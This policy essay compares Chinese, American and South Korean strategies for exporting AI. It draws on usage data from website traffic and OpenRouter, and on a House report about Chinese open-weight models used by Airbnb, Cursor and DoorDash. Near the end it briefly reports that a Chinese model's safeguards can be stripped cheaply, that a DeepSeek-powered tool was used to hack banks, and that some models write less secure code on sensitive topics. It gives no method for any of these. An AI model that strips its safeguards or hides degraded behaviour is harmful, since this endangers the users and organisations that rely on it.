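More than three quarters of the world's people live outside China, the United States and South Korea. A country that supplies them with AI can earn revenue, learn from how they use it and perhaps influence the rules their governments adopt. All three governments want these customers, and each is mostly trying to sell what its companies already do well at home.

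### What each country offers

China's offer to users abroad starts with models that are free to download. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) argues that Beijing wants AI systems that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export, but notes that developers find such models hard to make money from. Much of the profit would therefore have to come from what customers buy alongside them.

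China's most obvious way to win users abroad is through devices. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), divides the AI industry into eight layers and compares China with a "G7+" bloc that includes the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. They judged China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They judged the bloc dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and digital services, and slightly ahead in communications networks. They rated the two sides equal in AI models. In their view, China could become the default supplier of robots, networks and models to developing countries that are building up their manufacturing, but only if foreign markets stay open to it. China can't yet supply many AI chips with these products, since Huawei shelved its plans to sell them worldwide.

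China uses diplomacy to support its AI sales abroad. In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened Shanghai's annual AI conference in person for the first time and promised to provide AI as an "international public good", according to *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026). China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization there. Many analysts see it as a rival to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. China had already proposed a global governance initiative in 2023 and a plan to build other countries' AI skills in 2024. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Washington should respond, though they concede that China's efforts may have been more performance than substance.

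American companies mostly sell online access to closed models and the cloud services that run them. This brings in money directly and lets a developer fix or withdraw a model at any time. The government's export program is meant to add packages of chips, models and applications, but it had named no winning package by late August. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* defends the program by arguing that the country with the largest ecosystem will win. The United States, though supposedly frontier-first, therefore also has a strategy of wide use abroad.

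In June, the export control on Mythos/Fable led Anthropic to suspend the public version, Fable 5, for all users days after its launch. Goujon and colleagues report that the shutdown angered businesses and middle powers and increased the appeal of models that nobody can switch off.

South Korea's main AI export is memory chips, which should be in demand whichever country's models become popular, but investors sometimes doubt this. Lim and Wen write that the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 contributed to a sharp fall in South Korean and American chip shares, presumably because a strong model from a company with few chips made investors less certain about demand for chips.

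The South Korean government also wants to sell AI to countries that trust neither Washington nor Beijing, as Ha Jung-woo has argued. But its own frontier project will run on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, so a foreign ministry that bought South Korean AI to avoid depending on the United States would probably still depend on American chips. Goujon and colleagues expect middle powers to struggle to build credible alternatives. South Korea is better placed than most because it makes memory chips and has several respectable models, but it offers buyers less independence than its government implies.

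### Visits to chatbot websites

RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) is the most systematic comparison by country. It uses estimates of monthly visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and 13 Chinese AI services, made by the traffic-tracking company Similarweb. The data run from April 2024 to August 2025, so they predate Kimi K3 and all other models released in 2026.

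Total visits rose from about 2.4 billion a month to nearly 8.2 billion. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits jumped from 3 percent to 13 percent in two months. By August it had fallen to about 7 percent, or 570 million visits. Chinese services passed 10 percent of visits in 30 countries and 20 percent in 11. Their largest gains were in developing countries and countries with close ties to China.

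Wang and Siler-Evans then tested whether price, language support or diplomacy explained these patterns, and none did so well. Chinese services cost a sixth to a quarter as much as American ones, but most people use free versions. Chinese models had nearly caught up in the number of languages they supported. China had announced AI cooperation with more countries than the United States had, and earlier, but such agreements are unlikely to affect which chatbot people use. They concluded that American services probably led because they came first and had better models, which suggests that capability mattered more than price to ordinary users.

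Similarweb doesn't count phone apps, models that people run on their own computers, or APIs, which let one company's software send requests to another company's model. APIs brought in about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 28 percent of OpenAI's. The uncounted use on people's own computers mostly involves Chinese models, because most leading American ones can't be downloaded. The 7 percent is therefore probably too low as a share of all use, though nobody knows by how much.

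### Developers' choices on OpenRouter

Developers who use APIs have behaved very differently. OpenRouter, a service that lets them use many companies' models through one account, publishes how many tokens each model processes. These are the main figures for Chinese models' share.

| Date | Chinese share of tokens | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% | Open models | ARY News |
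| 2025, highest level | Nearly 30% | Open models | ARY News |
| February 2026 | 61% | Probably only the ten most-used models | Gülen |
| April 2026 | 52%, up from 15% a year earlier | Nine largest developers | CodeSOTA |
| Mid-2026 | More than 50% | Open models | Asplund |

The first two figures come from a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* wrongly presented them as shares of the world's total AI use. The February figure comes from Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026), and the April figure from CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). Asplund wrote in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese models had been a small fraction of use until March, which doesn't fit the earlier counts. In all three 2026 figures, Chinese models handle about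 half of the traffic or more.

Chinese models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. CodeSOTA notes that tokens from the most expensive developers cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If every non-Chinese token cost ten times as much as a Chinese one, a 52 percent share of tokens would amount to about 10 percent of spending. Asplund reports that cheaper tokens cut OpenRouter's revenue per token by about 60 percent.

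OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are developers who want to compare models and switch between them, so they probably care about price more than most users do. The data leave out banks that have contracts with OpenAI, people using chatbots, and companies that run Qwen on their own servers, so they undercount the use of both American and Chinese models.

Even these customers don't choose on price alone. The investor Tunguz (2025) found that very large price differences had shifted only part of the demand, and that businesses kept using closed models for work they considered critical. Customers also switch between Chinese developers. DeepSeek's share of open-model use on the platform fell from nearly 80 percent in early 2025 to 40 percent by the end of the year, as users moved to Qwen and other Chinese models.

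### Chinese models inside American companies

Chinese models also have users in the United States. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into where Chinese open-weight models come from, how developers train them and how companies obtain them. The committees got documents and briefings from three companies, which they used as case studies.

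- Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.
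- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) gives the fullest account of these details. They are the best evidence in the report because they come from the companies themselves, but they don't show how common such use is. The committees call the cases illustrative, and DoorDash's threshold is so low that 25 families could have cost as little as $125,000 in total.

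The committees rely on weaker figures for the wider economy. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports their finding that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year from the leading website for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one download can serve millions of customers or none. An April letter in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* said that Chinese models had grown from 1 percent to 30 percent of "global AI workloads". These figures closely resemble OpenRouter's, so the chairmen may have made the same mistake as ARY News.

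The committees also found that price, easy customization and good performance drive adoption, and that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. They accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by distillation, citing a September advisory from three US security agencies. They also describe free models as a deliberate strategy to create dependence. As evidence, the text published by the House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who favored combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quotation shows that some people near the Chinese government favor this strategy, but it's weaker evidence that Alibaba released Qwen for the same purpose.

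The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product for buyers. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The bill of materials is probably the easiest to defend, since Cursor's customers couldn't have assessed a model they didn't know about. Democrats take over the House in January, so the chairmen will soon lose the power to advance the recommendations themselves.

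Chinese state media had responded in August, before the report appeared. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are right about costs, at least until American developers offer something comparable.

### Whether a downloaded model creates dependence

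The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's and ZTE's telecom equipment, which Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove from American networks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) likewise argues that wide adoption of Chinese AI creates structural dependence, which gives Beijing leverage. Others usually reply that an open-weight model doesn't tie users to its developer, because a company can keep running its own copy even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms.

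The reply is correct on the narrow question of whether users can be cut off. Neither Alibaba nor Beijing can switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen, while Washington's action in June showed that a closed American model can become unavailable within days. The committees also accept that hosting models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data to China. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, and that the hardest case, a model embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. Switching would be inconvenient, but much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of cell towers.

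The reply is weaker for future models. If costs fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a company that kept using the same model would soon pay many times more than necessary for the same capability. It would want the next version, and the developer would set the terms for using it. The committees report that new licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

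It is unclear how likely that is. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a crackdown since January 2025, but the open releases have continued. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* sees signs that some models will be treated more strictly than others. Developers might also stop for commercial reasons, since Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* considers it uncertain whether their business strategies are viable in the long term. A customer could then move to another open model, as OpenRouter's users regularly do. But if the best alternatives are also Chinese, a single decision in Beijing could affect them all. Individual companies are therefore less dependent than the committees suggest, though the reply may underestimate how dependent whole countries are.

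Running a large model locally is also difficult because it takes so much memory. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up only half a byte, the model fills 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100s, before it answers any questions. A hospital in a poor country will rent that capacity, so it will depend more on a cloud company than on Moonshot. The cloud company may well be American, in which case an American firm earns revenue from the use of a Chinese model.

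Hosting a model locally does not fix flaws in the model itself. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company might never notice this in ordinary testing. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. A particular open model can still be unsafe, but outsiders can at least examine it closely.

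The committees treat misuse by criminals together with dependence, but it is a separate problem. They report that someone could strip most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for about $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks this autumn. Keeping Chinese models out of American companies wouldn't prevent attacks like these, because attackers can still download the models.

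### How strongly each tie holds

A customer who could switch models within six months may still find other parts of an AI system hard to replace. The strengths below are judgments based on the available evidence, not measurements.

| Tie | Who benefits most | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | China | Weak: it attracts customers but doesn't stop them from leaving |
| The model itself | Neither, for open models; the United States, for closed ones | Weak to moderate |
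| Software built around the model | Mostly American companies | Moderate, probably growing |
| AI chips and their software | United States | Strong |
| Robots, networks and other devices | China | Strong |
| Technical standards | Contested | Moderate: slow to form and slow to undo |
| Rules on data and content | Varies by country | Strong where governments enforce them |

Users attracted by a low price can leave as soon as a competitor charges less, but switching software is harder. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* argues that as models become interchangeable, power moves to the software between the user and the model, which determines what the model can access, remember and do. A company whose AI agent has accumulated two years of permissions, saved instructions and connections to company accounts may stay with the agent's supplier even when a better model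 is available elsewhere.

China's export strategy could create the most lasting dependence through hardware. A factory can replace a language model over a weekend if its software allows it, but it will use a robot for years and need spare parts throughout. Participants in the American debate about open models largely overlook this. The United States benefits from a similar dependence through Nvidia, because many developers are reluctant to switch from its software.

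Standards could extend these advantages. Goujon and colleagues describe a pattern in which China develops a technology at home, shows that it works, and then promotes international standards that suit its companies. JPMorganChase also lists influence over standards as a benefit of supplying infrastructure to much of the developing world. But companies don't have to follow a published standard unless buyers or regulators require it, and a good standard can make it easier for customers to combine products from different suppliers.

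Data rules can outweigh commercial ties. If a country requires medical records to stay within its borders, a model that a hospital can run locally becomes much more attractive than a foreign cloud service. Content rules could help China more directly. Wong and Fedasiuk worry that if other governments copy Chinese requirements on training data, permitted answers and registration, Chinese developers will already comply while American ones will face extra costs. Rules can also exclude Chinese suppliers, as the House chairmen propose for federal contracts.

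### Western open-weight models

In the United States, the debate over Chinese models is now partly about who will build the alternative. CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* recommends more American support for open models. According to an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, American leadership would depend on an open ecosystem reaching every sector, not on a single frontier model. This is close to the argument for prioritizing deployment, and Microsoft sells the cloud services on which many customers would run open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

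CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers open-weight models uniquely risky because developers can't withdraw them or update their safeguards after release. Dean Ball, who drafted the AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, wants official guidance that would make using Chinese models a regulatory risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, but Amodei's point about safeguards also applies to American open models.

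The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October, The Next Web reported. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

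A business could still save money by trying Ergo first and sending Claude only the 35 percent of tasks that Ergo fails. It would pay about 45 percent of what Claude alone would cost, provided it could tell which tasks had failed. Foreign customers would also get a model that the US government couldn't switch off. Kimi offers them the same protection and appears to be better at coding, so Amazon will have to improve Ergo or persuade customers that a model's origin is worth some loss of quality.
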